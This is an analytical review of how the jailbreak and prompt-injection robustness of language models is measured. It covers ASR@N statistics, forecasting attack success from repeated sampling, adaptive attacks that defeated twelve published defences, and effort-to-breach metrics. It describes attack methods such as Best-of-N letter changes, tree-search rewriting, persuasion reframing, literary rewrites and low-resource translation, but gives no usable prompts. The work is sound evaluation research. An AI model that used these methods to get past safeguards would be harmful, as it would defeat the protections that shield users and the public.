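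Benchmarks contain many harmful goals, so researchers report ASR@N, the share of goals on which an attacker succeeds at least once within $N$ attempts. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives the wrong ASR@N because goals differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed on one goal in ten, and none succeed on the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 10% of the goals.

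The error can be large. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals against the small open model Qwen2.5-7B with an added defence. Overall, 1.77% of attempts succeeded. If every goal had been equally vulnerable, about 83% of the goals would have been achieved at least once in 100 attempts, but only 22% were.

Estimating each goal's success rate separately can produce the opposite error. Suppose every goal does have a 0.5% success rate per attempt, and the tester tries each one 20 times. About 90% of the goals will show no successes. If the tester assumes those goals have a success rate of zero, they will predict that about 10% of all goals will be achieved at least once in 200 attempts, when the correct figure is 63%. A good method has to allow success rates to differ between goals without assuming that every goal with no successes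 so far is impossible to achieve.

### Sampling the same prompt repeatedly

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) measured how much a model's answers to identical prompts vary. The first experiment sampled each prompt 100 times from Gemma 3N, a small Google model, at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable word. The failure rate rose only slightly with temperature, from about 5.5% at 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

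The second experiment used about 225 prompts from a public safety benchmark and four models, including GPT-4o. With three samples per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. A small group of prompts caused most of the failures, and some prompts failed all three times. Broadwater then took between 20 and 100 samples per prompt, depending on the temperature, and found that most estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores.

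Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the failure rate. This isn't quite right, because the average of three samples is noisier than the average of 100 but no lower on average. What shallow testing does underestimate is the number of prompts that ever fail. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row. Even 50 samples can't reveal much about rarer failures, since by the zero-failure bound 50 clean answers only support a failure rate below 6%. (The failures also include incoherent answers, so the rates aren't purely rates of harmful help.)

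*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, from each of five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable answer gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 samples did so on 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

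Some of this increase could come from the grader. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests that received only harmless answers would still have at least one flagged in 10,000 samples. A false-alarm rate that hardly affects an ordinary refusal rate can therefore account for most of the requests counted as failing at least once. It is less clear that false alarms explain the differences between models, since the same grader scored all five.

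### Estimating rare answers cheaply

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. The cheaper method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, mentioned earlier, samples from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. The researchers make this version by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. Let $P(y_i \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y_i$ to request $x$, and let $Q(y_i \mid x)$ be the same probability for the unsafe version. With $h(y_i)$ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples of the unsafe version is

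$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Each occurrence from the unsafe version then counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives the answer about 50 times, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 recovers the original model's rate of one in 10,000. About 95% of the time, 500 samples from the original model would not include the answer.

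In the tests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. But the ordinary samples can't confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000, so the smallest estimates are largely unchecked. The method also requires the model's weights, so an outside tester couldn't use it on most commercial models.

Because each estimate takes little compute, the researchers could test how rewording a request changes the risk of a harmful answer. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting the risk from another.

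### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get around this by using a small sample of prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a large collection is. They define a prompt's elicitation probability, $f(x)$ in the earlier formulas, as the chance that a single sampled response shows a given behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because two prompts that the model has just refused may have very different chances of working next time.

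They first turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the top of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel form, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line:

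$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the riskiest prompt among $n$, they set $S$ to $1/n$, solve for the score, and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 works 1% of the time. The forecast is then about 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester could make this forecast even if every attempt in the sample had failed.

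For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on two Claude models and the base models behind them, then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250.

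The Gumbel method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, while the simpler method did so 72% of the time. The direction of the Gumbel method's errors is fairly reassuring, because developers would presumably rather overestimate the danger than underestimate it.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this isn't the true chance of harmful help. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

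The method forecasts a maximum, so it comes closer to measuring worst-case safety than any replay of user conversations does. But the maximum is over $n$ prompts drawn at random from one source, whereas $W(b)$ is over everything an attacker can find within the budget. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. They note that actual adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

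They also hope that developers can build suitable samples from past usage. This would be the most direct way to estimate the worst case from natural traffic, but they didn't test it, and such samples could still lack the prompts that skilled attackers would use.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

An attacker can keep trying the same goals instead of drawing new prompts from a large collection. In Best-of-N jailbreaking (Hughes et al., 2024), a program makes random changes to a request, such as altering letters or capitals, and resubmits it until one version works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) introduces SABER, a method for predicting how successful such an attack will be.

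SABER assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, $\theta$, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution across goals, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Near zero, the density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}$, so a small $\alpha$ means that many goals are almost unbreakable. After $N$ attempts, the unbroken goals are mostly those with $\theta$ below about $1/N$. Their share falls as a power of the number of attempts, roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$.

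Feng and colleagues make $n$ attempts at each goal, count the successes, and find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. They then start from the measured ASR@n and extend the curve:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Attacks with the same success rate after 100 attempts per goal can have very different rates after 1,000, depending on $\alpha$. Suppose an attack has reached 20% of goals after 100 attempts each, leaving 80% unbroken. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by $10^{-0.4}$, or about 0.40. That leaves 32%, so the attack reaches about 68% of goals. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.79 and the attack reaches about 36%.

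Without the Beta assumption, the range is even wider. If the 80% were unbreakable, the attack's success rate would stay at 20% however many attempts were made. If all the goals were equally vulnerable, the unbroken share would fall to $0.8^{10}$, and the success rate would reach 89%. Any other mix of fixed success rates gives a figure between these two. A report of ASR@100 alone leaves out the useful information, which is how often attempts succeeded on the broken goals.

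Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful goals with three attacks, two models and two graders. The table shows ASR@1000 as a percentage, forecast from 100 attempts per goal and scored by the benchmark's own grader. The last column is calculated as if each goal's observed success rate were its true rate.

| Attack | Model | Measured | SABER | Face value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained suffix writer | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2 | 74.3 | 63.4 |
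| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6 | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| Trained prompt rewriter | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.97 | 99.7 | 97.5 |
| Trained suffix writer | Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random letter changes | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 96.4 | 81.1 |
| Trained prompt rewriter | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7 | 96.4 | 86.5 |

Across all 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the face-value method. SABER's largest error was about six points. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact, so it tended to make the models look slightly safer than they were.

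These are good results, but all the attacks were very successful. The lowest measured ASR@1000 was 72%, and a forecast can't miss by much when the true figure is close to 100%. A developer with a well-defended product would be more interested in cases like the 20% example, where a small error in $\alpha$ matters more and there are fewer successes to estimate it from.

The tests also show that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the suffix writer succeeded more often than random letter changes on the first attempt, but the letter changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 17 points by 1,000. Testing each goal only once would therefore have identified the wrong attack as the stronger one for an attacker who can repeat attempts with a simple script.

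### Disputes over the curve

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to extrapolate their results beyond 100 attempts with a Beta distribution, but it didn't fit. The attack failed all 100 attempts on many goals, so they assumed that some goals had no chance of success and fitted the distribution to the rest. For the three models they fitted, the curve predicted success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 attempts, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Even its predictions for 1,000 attempts were slightly below the rates measured at 100.

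They blame the data's bimodal shape, with some goals achieved on nearly every attempt and a long tail achieved only rarely. This is a fair objection to the Beta assumption but a weaker one to SABER itself, because Zhang and colleagues used a different fitting method. SABER's anchored formula also starts from the result at 100 attempts, so it always matches that result, though it could still get the slope wrong.

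It is also hard to tell whether the surviving goals are unbreakable. If one attempt in 1,000 breaks a goal, that goal has a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so it usually looks the same as one that no attempt can break. The difference greatly affects the forecast, because most goals of the first kind will be broken within a few thousand attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenged the power law itself. In its model, the logarithm of a goal's success rate follows a bell curve across goals, which leaves fewer nearly unbreakable goals than a Beta distribution does. The exponent that plays the role of $\alpha$ then grows with the number of attempts instead of staying constant. In the data, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000. Making ten times as many attempts breaks about a fifth of the remaining goals if the exponent is 0.1,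 and 99% if it is 2.

Biroli fitted both models to the first 100 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests and compared their forecasts with results from up to 10,000 attempts. On two small Qwen models, the new model's forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. The new model was also more accurate with a stricter grader and on requests left out of the fit.

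A power law will eventually overstate the attacker's success if some goals really are unbreakable, but will understate it if the exponent keeps growing. In the example with 20% success at 100 attempts, a fixed exponent of 0.1 gave 36% at 1,000, but an exponent that averaged 0.2 over the added attempts would give about 50%. SABER's forecasts were mostly too low, which fits a growing exponent better, though 12 results that share models and goals are weak evidence.

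Biroli's data don't rule out the first possibility either. Under the stricter labels, all 10,000 attempts failed on up to 43 of the 400 requests. The model assumes that these requests would eventually succeed, but their true success rates could be zero. A finite benchmark can also mislead in the other direction. Once only the hardest request remains, the curve follows that request's success rate and drops exponentially. Biroli thinks other researchers have mistaken this drop for a change in the underlying law.

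The grader may matter more than the choice of curve. Biroli's main grader flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind check, a person found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the main grader were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter grader. This implies that the main grader wrongly flagged nearly 4% of all answers. If those false alarms were spread evenly, about 98% of completely safe requests would be flagged at least once in 100 attempts. A forecast could then predict the grader's future verdicts very accurately and still be a poor guide to harm.

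### More of the same attack

All of these methods can estimate what an attacker would gain by repeating something the tester has already tried. These estimates are useful because attackers do repeat themselves, and running the extra attempts is expensive. They also correct refusal rates based on one attempt per request, which can make a model look much safer than it is against someone who uses a script to retry.

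A forecast for one attack doesn't apply to another, even on the same model and goals. SABER used 100 attempts per goal with the suffix writer to forecast that the attack would reach 74.3% of goals on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts, and the forecast was accurate to within a percentage point. An attacker who switched to the prompt rewriter would have reached almost all of the goals, which no one could have predicted from the suffix writer's results. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the fitted parameters as properties of a particular attack, model, grader and set of goals.

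Biroli also excludes attacks that revise each prompt based on the last response, because the model assumes that every random change is drawn independently and from the same distribution.

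## Benchmark scores compared with adaptive attacks

A forecast based on a few attempts assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method. To find out what a different method would achieve, researchers keep the model or defence the same and change the test. The results show how much they can infer from a score on one set of prompts about attacks outside that set.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

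In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences by tuning their attacks to each one. Most of the defences, which had stopped almost every attack in their original tests, failed more than 90% of the time against the tuned attacks.

Only two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks. The rest target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model reads while working for someone else. Some defences add protective wording to the model's instructions, and some train the model on known attacks. Others run a separate classifier over the text, or plant a secret signal and check whether an injected instruction has disturbed it.

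The attacks came from four families. Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which changes of wording should help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it when its prompts work. Search methods keep a pool of promising prompts and repeatedly have a language model alter them. The fourth was human red-teaming, in which more than 500 people competed online to break the defences.

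A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that emphasise the user's real request. Attacks found by search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every harmful goal when the attacker used reinforcement learning.

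A few defences held up slightly better. A classifier called PIGuard let through 71% of the attacks. MELON, which runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious repeated actions, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked. Testing a defence against attackers who don't know how it works can therefore overstate its strength, at least if real attackers can find out.

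Contest participants together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program, but a developer estimating the worst case should care about the best attacker anyway.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure, so the benchmarks differ, and they chose the attack that seemed most promising against each one. PIGuard's 71% attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that it is better than a defence with a 95% rate. Some attackers also had generous access, for example to a classifier's confidence score. But the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so grading errors can't explain the results.

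### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), makes a similar comparison for three current commercial models from Anthropic, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It uses 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories and tests the models without the filters and monitoring of a finished product.

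In the tree search, an uncensored open model wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and rewrote the rest in response to the target's replies, for up to three rounds. Iterative rewriting used a similar loop. One-shot persuasion reframed the request without feedback from the target, using tactics such as appeals to authority or role play. The fixed disguises included encodings and stock templates.

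A fast scorer flagged possible successes, and five judge models from five companies reviewed them. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. The judges did not review attempts that the scorer missed, so the true rates may be higher. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Uses feedback | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
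|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Iterative rewriting (partial runs) | Yes | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |

Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on at least eight times as many goals as the fixed disguises. Tree search succeeded on 667 goals, while the disguises succeeded 80 times in all, which means they worked on at most 80 goals, or 1.0%. The percentages differ by a factor of about 50 because a whole tree search counts as one attempt, while each of the six disguises tried on a goal counts separately.

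The persuasion results make it harder to attribute the gap to adaptation alone. Persuasion used no feedback from the model, yet it worked almost as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. About half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in its first round, presumably before the attacker had learned much from the replies. Both attacks use wording written for the particular goal, unlike the fixed disguises.

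### Empty replies and conditional rates

Fable 5 seems more robust than Opus 4.8 under tree search, but it returned an empty reply much more often. Across tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of attempts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Franco therefore also calculated success rates among only the attempts that received a non-empty reply.

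For tree search, dividing by the shares just given yields conditional rates of about 9.4%, 9.0% and 11.5%, lower than the published 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. The results differ because the shares pool both attacks, and the models left tree search unanswered more often than persuasion. The table below shows the separate shares implied by the counts and conditional rates, which average out to the pooled shares.

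| Attack and measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search: share with a reply (implied) | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search: success among replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: share with a reply (implied) | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: success among replies | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 nearly disappears under tree search. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to this attack came from declining to engage. The large differences remain under persuasion attacks, so empty replies can't explain those differences.

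This analysis is useful, but "declining" needs careful interpretation. A written refusal counts as a reply, so the conditional rates still include ordinary refusals. An empty reply could come from the model, a filter or a technical fault, and the study doesn't separate these. Each model also replied to a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most dangerous ones, its remaining prompts were a different test from the one Opus 4.8 faced.

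The unconditional rate is probably the better measure of protection, because an attacker who gets an empty reply gets no help. The conditional rate is more useful for predicting what might happen after an update. If a developer made Fable 5 less evasive to reduce over-refusal, the model could lose some of the protection that the empty replies provided.

The difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could also come partly from changes in the attack. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, with a different scorer guiding the tree search and a newer attacker model, because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available.

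Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally with both attacks, and reports that the gap between the models was instead 16-fold or more on persuasion and "exactly zero" on tree search among answered attempts. But the study's own rates for answered tree search attempts are 9.7% and 12.1%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. It also isn't obvious that a stronger attacker should help equally with both, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while tree search gives a weak writer more chances.

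In *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares jailbreak methods with the same number of calls to the target, replacing one small attacker model with another moved the average success rate of individual methods by up to 10.8 percentage points. This makes the exact size of the 7.2-point difference between the two Fable models on persuasion doubtful. It doesn't show that the new attacker caused the difference, because the targets and starting rates were different.

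### New wording without an adaptive attacker

A fixed set of attacks can also produce a large gap if its wording is unfamiliar. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* took harmful requests from a public benchmark and used a language model to rewrite them as five kinds of literary, philosophical or bureaucratic exercise. The rewriting model had no information about which model would receive the prompts or how it replied. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% on the original requests to a headline figure of 55.75%.

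(The benchmark also reports 55.14% for the rewritten prompts alone. The headline figure therefore can't be an average that includes the originals, which would have pulled it below 55.14%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.)

The three judge models had instructions to call an answer unsafe when uncertain, which may have inflated the success rates. But the original requests had a low success rate under the same grading, so strict grading by itself can't explain the gap. The success rate also varied with the style of the prompt, and was 36.8% for stream of consciousness and 64.7% for theological debate.

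These rewrites are a static attack set, like the disguises that succeeded at most 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The results aren't directly comparable because the models and judges were different, but the contrast shows that static attack sets can differ a lot in difficulty. Developers have had years to train against well-known encodings and role-play templates, and a model can learn to refuse these without learning to recognise the same intent elsewhere.

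Classifiers that check messages for harmful content can have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into training data. The new prompts could also have been harder, but Granite's small drop suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the results.

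### Three kinds of score for GPT-6 Astra

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports how the model scored on production cases, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and against attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach as the model replies. All three tests exclude the safeguards around the model.

The multi-turn test comes closest to measuring worst-case safety. The model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots the pass rate against the attack budget, which is more informative than an average over single attempts, but the curve covers only the attackers that OpenAI built.

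OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test, and that the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. This result is better evidence of general robustness than a high score on familiar attacks would be.

The next table compares the first two kinds of score for five models. The biology and production-chat columns are average safety scores, where 1 is best, and the jailbreak columns show the percentage of attack prompts refused.

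| Model | Severe biology requests | Severe biology jailbreaks | Cyber production chats | Cyber jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.958 | 12.1% | 0.928 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 10.3% | 0.983 | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.985 | 73.0% | 0.951 | 87.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.998 | 81.3% | 0.957 | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 98.2% | 0.970 | 91.5% |

In biology, the production-chat and jailbreak scores rank every pair of models in the same order except GPT-6 Sol and Astra, which tie on production chat. In cybersecurity, the two scores agree on the order of only six of the ten pairs, and guessing would match about five. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best production-chat score of the five models in cybersecurity but the second-worst jailbreak score.

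The agreement in biology is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it comes from a wide gap between the two older models and the three newer ones. The jailbreak prompts targeted the older models, which would lower their jailbreak scores regardless of how they handled ordinary requests.

### Predicting the level of robustness

A benchmark score could predict how often attacks will succeed, which of two models is more robust, or whether a new version has improved. The evidence is weakest for the first. Defences that had attack success rates near zero on fixed tests later failed about 70% to 100% of the time. A developer who measures a 1% attack success rate on a familiar test set can't rule out a rate close to 100% on another.

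*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco, found the same problem in commercial models. It tested 15 closed models with fixed single prompts and with attacks that adapted over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates on the single prompts, 2.2% and 2.7%, but 11.2% and 24.7% under multi-turn attack. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding such increases, though it also reported a lower multi-turn rate for at least one model.

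All three Amazon Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks, and the attack success rate against Nova Lite was 34.7 points lower. Allowing more turns can't weaken the strongest attacker, who could always stop after one message, so the multi-turn attacks must have been poorly matched to the models' weaknesses. An adaptive test can therefore understate the worst case too, and a developer should keep the highest failure rate from any credible test.

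These prompt sets come from lists of harms, public benchmarks, attacker models and cases chosen for difficulty, so none is a random sample of user traffic. OpenAI's production-chat set is closer to one, but it covers only cybersecurity requests. The comparisons therefore don't directly measure how well a refusal rate on natural traffic predicts how often adaptive attacks succeed. Measuring that would require both rates for each of a fairly large number of models. But there is little reason to expect natural traffic to predict attack success rates much better than these benchmarks do, since it also leaves out wording that no one has tried.

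### Predicting the ranking of models

Benchmark scores give some information about which models are safer. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared 24 models on established tests and on newly generated prompts. A language model wrote the new safety prompts from records of real AI incidents, and automated checks removed any that were off topic. Three small open models answered candidate prompts during generation so that the generator could avoid ones that were too easy.

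Models' average scores on seven established refusal tests had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.670 with their scores on the new prompts. The two sets of scores put about five in six pairs of models in the same order, compared with half expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.478 to 0.841, so the agreement is clearly better than chance.

The correlation falls to −0.016 when the safety score also includes two content-moderation tests, bringing the total to nine. These two tests check whether a model's output contains harmful language. A model that often refuses gives a moderation classifier little to judge, and Deniz and colleagues found that moderation scores tended to fall as the new refusal scores rose. A combined safety score can therefore be worthless for ranking models even if some of its parts are informative.

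SSP-Bench's new prompts weren't adapted to the models under test. Those models all answered the same finished set, and the panel of small models was separate from them. The correlation therefore shows that refusal tests can predict how models rank on other refusal tests with new wording, but it leaves open whether they can predict which model will hold out longest against an attacker who responds to its answers.

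Some of the correlation may also reflect a general tendency to refuse. Claude 3.5 scored 99.3% on both the old and the new safety tests, but it refused about a third of harmless requests in both over-refusal tests. Including over-refusal scores in the comparison would help separate caution from skill at recognising harm.

Some models still scored very differently on the new prompts than on the combined static tests. Five that had scored at least 93% on the static tests refused fewer than 70% of the new prompts. One of them, Llama 3.3-70B, fell from 93.8% to 51.7%, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. Deniz and colleagues chose prompts partly because models disagreed on them, so these differences are probably larger than a random selection would have shown.

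Cisco's results give more reason to doubt that single prompts can rank models by their resistance to adaptive attack. Its published ranges imply that Nova Lite failed on at least 42% of single prompts, compared with 18.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The order reversed under multi-turn attack, where Nova Lite failed at most 31% of the time, compared with 73.4% for Gemini.

New wording alone can also reverse a ranking. The gaps between original and rewritten requests published with the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* imply that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 failed on about 1.6% of the original requests, against roughly 2.7% for Anthropic's three models. On the rewritten requests, Kimi failed 74.1% of the time and Anthropic's models 16.7%. When failure rates on the original requests are this low, a one-point difference is poor evidence of which developer's models are more robust.

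The grader can also change a ranking. In the AI4I study, Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models no matter how many judges had to agree. But the least robust model was Opus 4.8 when the rule required one or two judges, and Fable 5.1 when it required three or more. The claim that Fable 5 did best is therefore much better supported than any claim about which model did worst.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much an attack's measured success can depend on the scorer. Translating requests into languages with little training data had a 96.0% success rate, the highest of eight attacks, under a scorer that looked for refusal phrases. Under another scorer, the same attack's rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. In many cases, one of the models had translated the request back into English without answering it.

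A refusal benchmark seems useful for telling apart models with clearly different failure rates, at least on similar tests. It is much less useful for choosing between models near the top, where scores are close and a different attack or grader can reverse the ranking.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's cybersecurity figures don't support using benchmark scores even to tell which of two models is more robust. The production-chat score rose from 0.928 for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol, closing about three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks rose only from 57.0% to 59.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

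From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the production-chat and jailbreak results moved in opposite directions. Someone who saw only the production-chat score would have expected a large gain from the earlier update and a small loss from the later one, but the reverse happened on jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* cites the rise in cyber jailbreak refusals from 59% to 91.5% as evidence of more robust refusals. The size of the increase is hard to interpret, given which models the prompts targeted, but it is more believable that refusals improved because Astra also did better against the multi-turn attackers.

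The biology results are more encouraging because both measures fell slightly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then rose for Astra. The fall in the jailbreak score was again too small to distinguish from chance, so the measures clearly agree only on the rise for Astra. One case is too little to support a general rule, but it does show that training can improve a model's handling of both ordinary harmful requests and attacks.

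A single update can also make a model more robust in one respect and less robust in another. In the AI4I study, the success rate of tree search on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, while the success rate of one-shot persuasion across all goals rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. An average of the two rates would show only the decline in robustness, which a test of child safety alone would miss.

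Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker than Fable 5 did. If that attacker was stronger, it should have made Fable 5.1 look worse, so the child-safety improvement is probably real. The decline on persuasion is harder to trust because a stronger attacker could have caused part of it. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the effect of the attacker from that of the model, but Franco hadn't done this when the study came out.

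## Measuring safety by what an attack costs

A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker stopped early. Testers can avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as a successful attack, trying until they succeed, and reporting the hours, money or attempts it took. They look for the smallest budget at which the attack works, instead of estimating $W(b)$ at a fixed budget $b$.

### Effort to breach

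The idea is much older than chat models. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, complained that the security ratings of the time described the safeguards in a system but not how well it would resist attack. Reliability engineers already had such a measure for accidental failures, which was the time until the next one. Time wouldn't work for security, because even a very weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed using the attacker's effort, which could include money, working hours and skill. If $E$ is the effort spent before the next breach, then

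$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

is the probability that the system survives an attack of effort $e$. (This $R$ is unrelated to the average failure rate defined earlier.) OpenAI's curve for GPT-6 Astra, which plots the pass rate against the number of attempts, is a simple version of this function.

Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and described several weaknesses in the analogy. Reliability engineers can often assume a fixed operational profile, but attackers abandon methods that fail and invent new ones. It is also unclear whether each further hour of effort is more or less likely to succeed, since attackers may learn from their failures or may have already tried their best ideas. Attackers may not be independent, and a hundred people trying the same tricks may test a system little better than one person would. Some systems might survive unlimited effort, which would make the average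 effort to breach infinite.

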